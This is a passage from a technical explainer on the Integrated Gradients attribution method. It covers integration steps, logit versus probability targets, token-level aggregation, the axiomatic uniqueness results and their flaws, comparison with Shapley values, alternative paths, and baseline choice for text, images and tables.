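Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the error within 5 per cent. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. The defaults in current libraries are near the lower end of the 20 to 300 range. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page and Seldon's *Integrated Gradients* page for its Alibi library both give a default of 50 steps with Gauss-Legendre quadrature. The Xplique example also uses 50 steps.

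Large language models often need many more steps. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap shrank little beyond around 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly and less steadily, so they used 1,000 steps for it. A default of 50 is only a starting point for such models, and a number that works for one may be too small for another of the same size.

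The number of steps can also vary within one analysis. The final calculation in *XU-RS* compared a prompt with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, about 28 per cent of what 2,048 points for every reference would have required. This count excludes the earlier runs and checks, so the whole procedure saved less. With a large dataset, an analyst can likewise run every example with a moderate number of steps, then use more steps only for those that fail the check.

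Each step needs a forward and a backward pass for each example. A ranking based on 10,000 table rows at 50 steps takes 500,000 of each, which is manageable for a small network. Generated text takes more computation per example because every output token needs its own attribution. For a 25-token answer at 500 steps, the model must process 12,500 interpolated inputs.

Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Captum's *FAQ* explains that the software makes one copy of the input for each step. Fifty copies of a 224 × 224 pixel colour image take only about 30 megabytes at four bytes per number, but the backward pass also needs the network's internal activations for every copy. Captum can process the copies in smaller batches, which takes longer but computes the same average, so this is better than reducing the number of steps.

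### Logits or probabilities

For a classifier, the analyst has to choose whether to attribute a logit or a probability. Saturation matters less to this choice with IG than with raw gradients. Even if the probability is flat at the example, IG includes the gradients from the part of the line where it was rising, and the attributions sum to the full change in probability between the baseline and the example.

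The softmax still mixes the classes. If p_c is the probability of class c and z_c its logit, the slope of the probability is

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ).

The second term in the brackets is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, a feature added 1 to the logit for "cat" and 3 to the logit for "dog". When both classes have a probability of 0.5, the average slope is 2, so the slope of the cat probability is 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. An attribution of the probability therefore depends on how a feature affects one class's logit relative to the others.

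Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, recommends using logits, arguing that the softmax is a fixed transformation that adds nothing the model has learned, and that it saturates and couples the classes. Xplique also recommends the layer before the softmax. Hentschel first subtracts the average of all the logits from each one, which cancels any function added to every logit. With logits of 2a + 5b and 5b, the average is a + 5b, so the first centred logit is a and the irrelevant feature b gets no attribution.

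A difference between two logits removes the shared function too, and its sign is easier to interpret. *Beyond Attention* (2026) applies IG to a model that uses gut bacteria to distinguish people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people. The paper attributes the disease logit minus the healthy logit, so a positive attribution means that a species moved the model's output towards the disease.

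The integral can also be much harder to compute for a probability than for a logit. Suppose a two-class model's logit rises steadily from −50 to 50 along the line. Its slope is constant, so a single step gives the exact change of 100. The probability rises from almost 0 to almost 1, but nearly all of the increase happens in the middle tenth of the line. Ten right-endpoint steps give a total of 2.5 instead of 1, because one point lands on the steepest part and the rule uses the slope there for a whole interval. Ten midpoint steps miss the steepest part and give 0.13. With 50 steps, both rules give 1.00.

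The choice between logit and probability also affects how much each example counts in a global average. Suppose the logit is a + b and the baseline is zero. When a = b = 1, each feature gets 1 unit of the logit and 0.19 of the probability. When a = b = 6, each gets 6 units of the logit and 0.25 of the probability. The second example therefore counts six times as much as the first in an average of logit attributions, but only about 1.3 times as much in an average of probability attributions. Averaging logit attributions gives confident predictions more weight, which may not be what the analyst wants.

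For generated text, Captum attributes the log-probability of each output token. These log-probabilities sum to the log-probability of the whole answer, so their attributions can be added too. To explain why the model wrote one word rather than another, attributing the difference between their logits is more direct.

### From embedding dimensions to one score per token

A language model receives each token as an index in a vocabulary, and the model's output cannot be differentiated with respect to an index. The analyst therefore applies IG to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. This gives one attribution per embedding dimension, often thousands for each token, which must then be combined into a single score for the token.

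Summing over the embedding dimensions preserves completeness, so the token scores still add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) defines a word's attribution this way, and Captum's code does the same, citing an implementation by one of the method's inventors. Taking the mean instead divides every score by the number of dimensions, which keeps the ranking and the signs but changes the total.

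The main alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared attributions. Inseq's *Aggregation functions*, from a library for interpreting text-generation models, offers it as an option, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares it with the mean. The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the output from one that opposes it. It can also reverse a ranking:

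| Token | Dimension attributions | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, −3 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Second | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Total | | 2 | 5.66 |

If the output changed by 2, the sums add up to exactly that and the norms don't. The norm does capture strong effects that cancel in the sum, which the first token may have had. But a single embedding dimension usually has no meaning of its own, and the norm depends on the choice of axes in the embedding space. Suppose a token's embedding moved by (1, 1) and the average gradient is also (1, 1). The attributions are 1 and 1, with a sum of 2 and a norm of 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns both vectors into (1.41, 0), so the attributions become 2 and 0. The sum is still 2, but the norm rises to 2, even though the model and the token are the same.

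Taking the norm also removes the easiest check on the integral. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) computed norms of IG scores with 20 steps and concluded that IG performs poorly for large language models because the interpolated inputs are far from ordinary text. At those inputs, the first few tokens received nearly all the attribution. This explanation is plausible, but numerical error may also have contributed, since 20 steps is far fewer than Wang and Atanasova needed for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The sum of the norms can't be used to detect that error.

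Analysts often combine the scores of several tokens. The tokenizer in Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial can split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and adding the two signed scores gives the word's contribution while preserving completeness. Wang and Atanasova take absolute values before adding scores across word pieces and answer tokens, so that opposite signs can't cancel. That suits their goal of finding the five most influential words, but the resulting scores are no longer shares of the output.

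Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* tutorial, which explains a classifier of film reviews, sums the scores over the embedding dimensions and then divides each review's scores by their norm. This makes the colours used to display the scores comparable between reviews, but it erases the difference between a review that moved the output a lot and one that barely moved it. A global ranking should therefore use the scores from before that division.

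## The axioms Integrated Gradients is built to satisfy

Many formulas besides Integrated Gradients divide F(x) − F(x′) exactly among the input features. Sundararajan and colleagues chose among them using axioms, properties that they argue every attribution method should have. They thought experiments were a poor way to choose. If an analyst alters the highest-scoring pixels and the output barely drops, the attribution method may be wrong, but the model may also be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike its training data. Whether a method satisfies an axiom can be settled by a proof that doesn't depend on the model or dataset. It is harder to establish whether these are the right axioms and whether they single out IG.

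Below, Aᵢ(F) is the attribution of feature i for a model F, with the input x and the baseline x′ fixed.

### Six axioms and the rules that break them

Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input x and the baseline x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(F) is not 0. The raw gradient breaks this axiom on the saturation function, where x raised the output from 0 to 1 but got a score of 0. Guided backpropagation breaks it on the same function.

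Sensitivity(b), also known as dummy, requires that Aᵢ(F) = 0 if F does not depend on xᵢ. One version of SHAP breaks this axiom because it fills in missing features by averaging the model over the data points that match the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example with the model F = x₂². Almost every data point is (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a very rare one is (5, 5). At (5, 5) the output is 25, compared with an average of 2.5. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the rare point, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference of 22.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25, although the model never uses x₁. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a protected attribute that it ignores.

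Implementation invariance requires that if F(x) = G(x) for every x, then Aᵢ(F) = Aᵢ(G) for every feature. Two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function, and the attributions should not depend on which weights training found. Sundararajan and colleagues test this axiom by comparing two networks, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the networks are equivalent. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the zero baseline.

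| Method | x₁ and x₂ on f | x₁ and x₂ on g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constants get no relevance | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

For IG, the output is flat over the first half of the line and has slopes of 1 and −1 over the second half, so x₁ gets 3 × 0.5 and x₂ gets 1 × (−0.5). DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of changes. On f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 0.5 and x₁ gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On g, the outer ratio is 1, but the ReLU around x₁ − 1 has a ratio of 2/3, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also fails this test, but the result depends on which LRP rule is used. If the rule assigns the network's constants their share of the relevance, as the basic rule described earlier does, LRP gives the same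 attributions on both networks, though they no longer add up to the output.

Linearity requires that Aᵢ(aF + bG) = a × Aᵢ(F) + b × Aᵢ(G). If a bank averages two models' scores, each input's attribution for the combined score should be the average of its attributions for the two models. Dividing each example's attributions by their norm breaks this axiom. Attributions of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and stay the same if the model's output doubles.

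Completeness requires the attributions to sum to F(x) − F(x′). Gradient × input violates it in the earlier x² example, giving 18 instead of 9. For IG, completeness implies Sensitivity(a), because features that equal their baseline values get 0 and the whole change goes to the one that differs. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this doesn't follow for every method. For example, a rule that always credits the whole change to x₁ satisfies completeness but gives x₂ nothing even when only x₂ differs from its baseline.

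Symmetry preservation requires that Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F) if swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F and the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Crediting features in a fixed order breaks this axiom. For F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, changing x₁ first has no effect because x₂ is still 0, so x₂ gets the whole output of 1.

### Path methods and cost sharing

A path method replaces IG's straight line with any route γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1:

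Aᵢ(F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. On the straight line this speed is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives the IG formula. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows how the choice of path affects attributions, using F = x₁x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always fill the unit square, so every path satisfies completeness, but only some paths give the two features equal attributions.

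Path methods also satisfy linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, provided the path doesn't depend on the model. Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that linearity and dummy together allow a feature's attribution to depend only on the input, the baseline and the model's slope for that feature, which is why these axioms lead to gradients. Suppose two models F and G have the same slope for feature i everywhere. Then F − G doesn't depend on feature i, so dummy makes the feature's attribution for F − G equal to 0, and linearity makes its attributions for F and G equal.

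Economists had already studied the same mathematics to share costs. In their version, F(x) is the cost of a project that meets the demands x₁, …, x_d of several participants, and each attribution is one participant's bill. IG with a zero baseline is the Aumann-Shapley method of 1974, which prices each participant's demand at its average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero.

In 2004 the economist Eric Friedman proved that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. A path from the baseline to the input is monotone if no feature's value reverses direction along it. Sundararajan and colleagues used this theorem to claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy those three axioms and implementation invariance.

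Sundararajan and colleagues then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Suppose x₁ and x₂ start equal and finish equal, but x₁ runs ahead for part of the way, after both have reached some value a. They constructed a symmetric function that is flat except on that stretch, where it equals (x₁ − a)(x₂ − a). The slope for each feature is the other feature's distance from a, so the lagging x₂ has the steeper slope and gets the larger attribution. That violates the symmetry axiom, so x₁ and x₂ have to move together.

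### Errors in the uniqueness proofs

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, cost shares are never negative, the cost function has no kinks and the baseline is zero. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths that reverse direction.

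Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), where both outputs are 0. The path goes from the baseline up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). x₁ gets an attribution of 1 because it increases while x₂ = 1, and x₂ gets −1 because it decreases while x₁ = 1. On any monotone path, x₂ would stay at 0 and both attributions would be 0. This path method still satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms allow methods that give a nonzero attribution to a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input.

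Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this problem. It says that if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no attribution may be negative. The example above violates this axiom because x₂ gets −1. With the new axiom, Lundstrom and colleagues can use Friedman's theorem even for models that sometimes decrease. They add a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, apply the theorem, and then use linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions. The result covers smooth networks, and networks with ReLU and max units as long as the paths don't run along the kinks. Their paper leaves open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is some average of paths, monotone or not.

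The claim that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry also has a gap. Lerma and Lucas note that the axiom does not constrain the path when two features start or finish at different values, so the path can curve in those cases. They give a formula that produces a straight line whenever the two features start equal and finish equal, and a curve otherwise. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), its path is x₁ = t + t², x₂ = t². For F = x₁x₂, this gives attributions of 5/6 and 7/6, where IG gives 1 and 1. Lerma and Lucas call the example artificial and see no reason to prefer it to the straight line, but it does disprove the claim.

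Even a stronger symmetry axiom doesn't rule out every path other than the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) considers an axiom requiring that swapping two features' values in both the input and the baseline also swaps their attributions. A curved path can satisfy this if the path between the swapped points is the mirror image of the path between the original points.

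### Four sets of axioms that do single out IG

In the journal version of the same paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) prove four uniqueness results, each with its own assumptions.

| Distinctive assumption | Other assumptions |
|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation | A single monotone path; affine scale invariance; linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity |
| Proportionality | Affine scale invariance; linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity |
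| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy; for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity |
| A fixed division of monomials | Continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change and the model is adjusted to match. A temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Gradients violate this axiom, as the example of recording b in hundreds showed. For path methods, the axiom also fixes the shape of the path. If every feature changes between the baseline and the input, an analyst can rescale the features so that the baseline becomes (0, …, 0) and the input (1, …, 1). The original path must be a stretched copy of the path between those two points. All the rescaled features start equal and finish equal, so symmetry preservation forces their path onto the diagonal,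 which excludes the bent path of Lerma and Lucas.

Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and F depends only on the sum of the features. For F = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216, and IG gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders of switching the features on, gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi had claimed that proportionality characterises IG, but their proof also relied on cost-sharing results. It assumed that linearity and affine scale invariance are enough to express an attribution as the difference between two sets of cost shares. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted this with a one-feature rule that always returns F(x′) − F(x), which satisfies both axioms but has the wrong sign.

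Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope of F for feature i is never above the slope of G for feature j between the baseline and the input, then i's attribution per unit of change from the baseline must not be above j's. In (x₁ + x₂)³ the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the attributions per unit must also be equal. IG satisfies this by giving each feature 36 per unit. The Shapley value violates it by giving 34 per unit to x₁ and 46 to x₂.

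The last characterisation starts from monomials, products of powers such as x₁²x₂. IG divides a monomial's output in proportion to the powers, so x₁ gets 2/3 and x₂ gets 1/3, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the more extreme case of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ to argue that an equal division seems naive. The continuity assumption extends the rule from polynomials to the smooth functions they approximate. This doesn't cover ReLU networks directly, but if each ReLU is replaced with increasingly close smooth versions, the IG attributions converge to those of the original network.

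These results show exactly which assumptions commit someone to IG, and some are easier to reject than others. Requiring a single path excludes the Shapley value by definition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors in a common fund than for the features of a model. They also doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose, and treat the axioms as a guide to where IG is suitable. Sarpong and Commey similarly view choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep.

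### Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

The Shapley value switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, following the edges of a box instead of the diagonal that Integrated Gradients follows. It credits each feature with the resulting change in output, averaged over all n! orders of the n features. With a fixed baseline, it satisfies all six axioms above, as well as affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.

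The function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline shows how the two methods can disagree. On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller value, so only x₁ has a non-zero slope, and IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. For the Shapley value, whichever feature moves first has no effect and the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. IG credits the bottleneck, while the Shapley value reflects the fact that the output needs both features. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. (For the same function at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 each.)

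The same function also shows that a small change in the inputs can reverse IG's ranking of them. IG attributes the whole output to x₁ at (0.99, 1) and to x₂ at (1, 0.99), while the Shapley attributions are 0.495 each at both points. At (1, 1), IG isn't defined, because the line runs along the kink, where the slopes don't exist. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can be this sensitive in networks with ReLU or max units, but that it changes at a limited rate if the model's slopes also change at a limited rate.

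The two methods are more closely related than these examples suggest. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's movement into m small steps and apply the Shapley value to the steps as separate features. Each random ordering of the steps is then a random walk through a grid, and as m grows, the walks concentrate around the diagonal. For a smooth function, the result converges to IG.

In practice, the choice between IG and the Shapley value often depends on computation. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, so even one sampled order of the pixels takes about 10,000 evaluations of the network, while IG takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. The Shapley value also requires running the network on mixtures of photograph pixels and black pixels, which are probably less like its training data than the dimmed photographs IG uses. However, IG needs gradients, so it can't explain a decision-tree model, whose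 output changes in jumps.

### Why the straight line suits hidden layers

Another argument for the straight line applies when the features are activations inside a network. The axes of a hidden layer are often arbitrary, unlike a table's columns, which have fixed meanings. An analyst can replace two activations, h₁ and h₂, with half their sum, u, and half their difference, v, and rewrite the rest of the network so that it computes the same output. The attribution of a third activation, h₃, should not depend on whether the analyst uses h₁ and h₂ or u and v.

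Suppose the rest of the network computes h₁h₂h₃, with a zero baseline and all three activations equal to 1. IG and the Shapley value both give 1/3 to each. In the new coordinates, the function is (u² − v²)h₃, with u = 1, v = 0 and h₃ = 1. Since v stays at 0, both methods in effect divide the output of u²h₃ between u and h₃. IG gives 2/3 to u and 1/3 to h₃, so the attribution of h₃ is unchanged. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each, so the attribution of h₃ rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because the analyst described the other two activations differently.

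If a method uses a single path that depends only on the baseline and the input, the path must be the straight line between them for the method to be consistent under such changes. In coordinates where the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 0), doubling the second coordinate leaves both endpoints unchanged, so the path must stay the same too. But doubling moves every point that isn't on the line through the endpoints, so the whole path must lie on that line. If the path moves back and forth along the line, the extra contributions cancel, and the attributions are still those of IG.

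This argument doesn't need the symmetry axiom, but it requires a stronger condition than affine scale invariance, which covers changes to one feature at a time and which the Shapley value satisfies. It also doesn't rule out methods that use the model or the data to choose the path, since the path could change with the coordinates. And it doesn't make the attributions of individual axes meaningful, because they still change if the analyst rotates the axes, as they did for the dimensions of a token's embedding.

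### Methods that leave the straight line

Most alternatives to the straight-line path come from work on images, where IG's maps are often noisy. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a fixed path, only the path integral above satisfies a short list of axioms. The choice of path remains open, and the paper's method derives it from a generative model of the data.

Guided IG moves the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the gradients are large and erratic. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that this preserves symmetry, but it breaks linearity because the path now depends on the model. Consider F = x₁x₂ + 10x₁, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope for x₂ is smaller, so in the simplest version of the method x₂ moves first, while x₁ = 0. It therefore gets 0, and x₁ gets 11. Applied to each term separately, the method gives 1/2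 to each feature for x₁x₂ and 10 to x₁ for 10x₁, so linearity would require 10.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

Manifold methods are meant to keep the intermediate images realistic. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. Enhanced IG follows a straight line between codes, and Manifold IG follows a shortest curved path.

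*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a path from the baseline to the image that introduces broad structure before details. It treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns, each with a size σᵢ. The largest pattern, of size σ₁, starts to appear immediately. Pattern i starts at the fraction (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁) of the path and takes a further fraction ω to appear fully. With the paper's setting of ω = 0.4, a pattern half as large as the largest starts at 0.3 and is complete at 0.7. With ω = 1, all the patterns grow together, which is ordinary IG.

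Kim and colleagues scored these methods by adding pixels to an image in order of attribution, then removing them in the same order, and subtracting the network's average confidence during removal from its average confidence during insertion. Higher is better. The comparison also included Blur IG, which gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the image. The results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for three image classifiers were:

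| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Making the intermediate images more realistic had almost no effect on the scores. Guided IG did better than ordinary IG here, but worse on two of the three networks with photographs of pets. Spectral IG had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network, and took about 16 per cent longer than IG. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues replaced half the pixels of small photographs, starting with those Spectral IG ranked highest, and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, lower than with any other method they tried.

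These image results come from the method's own developers. In a pilot study on text, Spectral IG came close to ordinary IG only when ω was large, so there is little reason to use it for language models. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that how they construct the path doesn't guarantee that the attributions reflect what the model does.

Spectral IG doesn't keep all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, although Kim and colleagues say it does. Suppose the difference between a tiny image and its baseline has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). The largest pattern alone has rows of about (1.17, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.45). The last pixel is the same in the image and the baseline, but along the path it moves nearly 0.45 away from that value and back, so it can pick up a non-zero attribution. The two pixels in the top row start and finish equal but take different routes, so the method can break symmetry preservation.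 Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry: if the classifier's output doesn't change when the image is rotated by a quarter turn or reflected, the attribution map rotates or reflects with the image.

### Whether attributions should have to add up

Defenders of completeness value it because it puts attributions on a fixed scale. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, and not just to choose the top class. If a premium is $300 above the baseline, the customer can expect the attributions to add up to $300. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign, and Sundararajan and Najmi treat it as part of the definition of the attribution problem.

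Critics see no need for completeness, especially when the aim is a ranking, because multiplying all of an example's attributions by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Completeness is also easy to satisfy artificially. For x² at x = 3, gradient × input gives 18, and halving that gives 9, the total that completeness requires with a baseline of 0. Some methods violate completeness by design, such as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, which averages IG over baselines placed along the line from the original baseline to the input. For x² from 0 to 3, with the baselines spread evenly, the total is 6 rather than 9. The missing 3 is the average output along the line minus the output at the original baseline.

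When only one feature changes, linearity and Sensitivity(a) already force its attribution to be a fixed multiple of the change in output, and completeness sets that multiple to 1. Suppose F and G both rise by 1, but a linear method gives the feature different attributions, p for F and q for G. Then qF − pG changes by q − p, which isn't 0, but linearity gives the feature an attribution of qp − pq = 0. This violates Sensitivity(a), so p and q must be equal.

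Dropping both completeness and Sensitivity(a) has larger consequences. The gradient at the input, multiplied by each feature's change from the baseline, satisfies every other axiom in the proportionality result and in the smooth version of the symmetric monotonicity result, but it gives 0 on the saturation function. Someone who rejects completeness therefore needs another reason to integrate, and Sensitivity(a) is the obvious candidate.

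A stronger objection is that completeness requires dividing the effect of an interaction among individual features. In the earlier example F = a × b, removing either feature removes all 6 units of output. Completeness rules out attributions of 6 and 6, and IG assigns 3 to each feature, although nothing in the model corresponds to 3 units that belong to a alone. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that IG doesn't describe interactions between features, so an analyst who needs to know about them has to measure them separately.

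## Choosing the baseline, and what a zero vector assumes

The axioms in the previous section hold for any baseline, so they don't help an analyst choose one. For example, a linear model might predict a city's electricity demand as 50 + 3t, where t is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 30 degrees, the prediction is 140. The temperature contributes 90 units compared with a day at 0 degrees, 30 compared with an average day at 20 degrees, and −15 compared with a day at 35 degrees. All three answers are correct. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of regression models in geoscience, concludes that attribution is ill-defined without a baseline, however simple the model.

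### The original case for zero

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's score is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, because tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If that picture were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions could reflect the microscope as well as the elephant.

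A black image meets both conditions for object recognition, since it shows no object and scores near zero. An image of random noise also contains no object, but Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a black baseline may show edges more cleanly. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, they also used zeros, for the features of every atom and pair of atoms. For a translation model, they set every token's embedding to zero except the start and end markers.

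"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for zero embeddings because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. The paper acknowledges that an all-zero embedding is not a valid input to a text model, whereas a black image is a valid input to an image classifier.

The near-zero condition suits probabilities over many classes. With 1,000 classes, a model that has no evidence would give each a probability of about 0.001, so a near-zero score is also a neutral one. In a two-class model, a probability near zero means the model is confident in the other class. A logit of zero has no fixed meaning, because all the logits can shift together without changing the probabilities.

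### Text baselines for current language models

Sundararajan and colleagues tested zero embeddings on a convolutional question classifier and a recurrent translation system. The argument for a zero baseline is weaker for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Most transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. The vectors (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) become identical, so a small embedding doesn't mark a word as unimportant to that layer. The unscaled vector does, however, also pass on to later layers. Rescaling can also make the integral harder to compute. A step of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one, so the slopes become steep near the zero end of the line.

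There is little direct evidence on how much the choice of baseline matters. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the IG attributions for a question-answering model, and speculated that the zero baseline was the main cause.

The usual alternatives are special tokens from the model's vocabulary. The padding token fills short texts up to a common length, and the mask token hides words that the model learns to guess during training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask because its embedding is trained to stand in for any word, so it should be about as close to one word as to another, whereas an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie close to a particular word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask, but suggests that training may change the padding embedding. It compared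 the model's output on inputs made up of only mask tokens or only padding tokens. With 25 or more tokens, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 for the mask and between 0.69 and 1.12 for padding. With a single token, the two were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the unknown token as another option for the baseline. This token stands for words outside the vocabulary, so a model may have learned to treat it as a rare word, such as a name, rather than as a missing one.

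The baseline should usually keep the markers that open and close a text, whichever token fills the other positions. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps these markers and the padding fixed, so their attributions are exactly zero. It fills the other positions with zeros, masks, padding or the average embedding, and aims for a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero.

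A fully masked text can still be unfamiliar to the model, because models like BERT typically learn from texts with only about 15 per cent of the tokens masked. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* therefore masks one word at a time and leaves the others in place. However, completeness then means that the word's embedding scores sum to the change in output when that word alone is masked, and one extra run of the model gives that sum without integrating. The word scores also need not add up to the change in output from masking the whole text, because this procedure can count joint effects more than once.

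Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it and don't learn a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that these models have no trained representation of missing information, and that zero embeddings and padding are both unfamiliar inputs. The paper uses the mask as its baseline because it studies a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. For an autoregressive model, a real alternative text may be easier to defend. If "the film was great" and "the film was dull" have the same number of tokens, an analyst can use one as the baseline for the other and explain the difference in the model's output, though the points between their embeddings still don't correspond to real text.

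### What zero means in images and tables

IG gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution. The article also points out that a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, yet it gets no attribution if the baseline is zero.

Values close to zero can also be misleading. Suppose a model computes a risk score of (s − 5)², where s is blood sugar in millimoles per litre and 5 is a healthy level.

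| Blood sugar | Risk score | Attribution from 0 | Attribution from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | −21 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A level of 3 is dangerously low, but with a baseline of 0 it appears to protect the patient, because a level of 0 is even worse. A level of 10 gets no attribution because the score is the same at 10 as at 0.

In standardised columns, zero is the average, so a zero baseline gives zero attribution to features with average values. When Higgs and colleagues used the mean state as the baseline for their Lorenz network, all three variables had little importance near the centre of the system's range. In rescaled images, zero can be a shade of grey. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) rescaled handwritten digits so that their pixels ran from −0.42 to 2.82, which put zero 13 per cent of the way from black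 to white.

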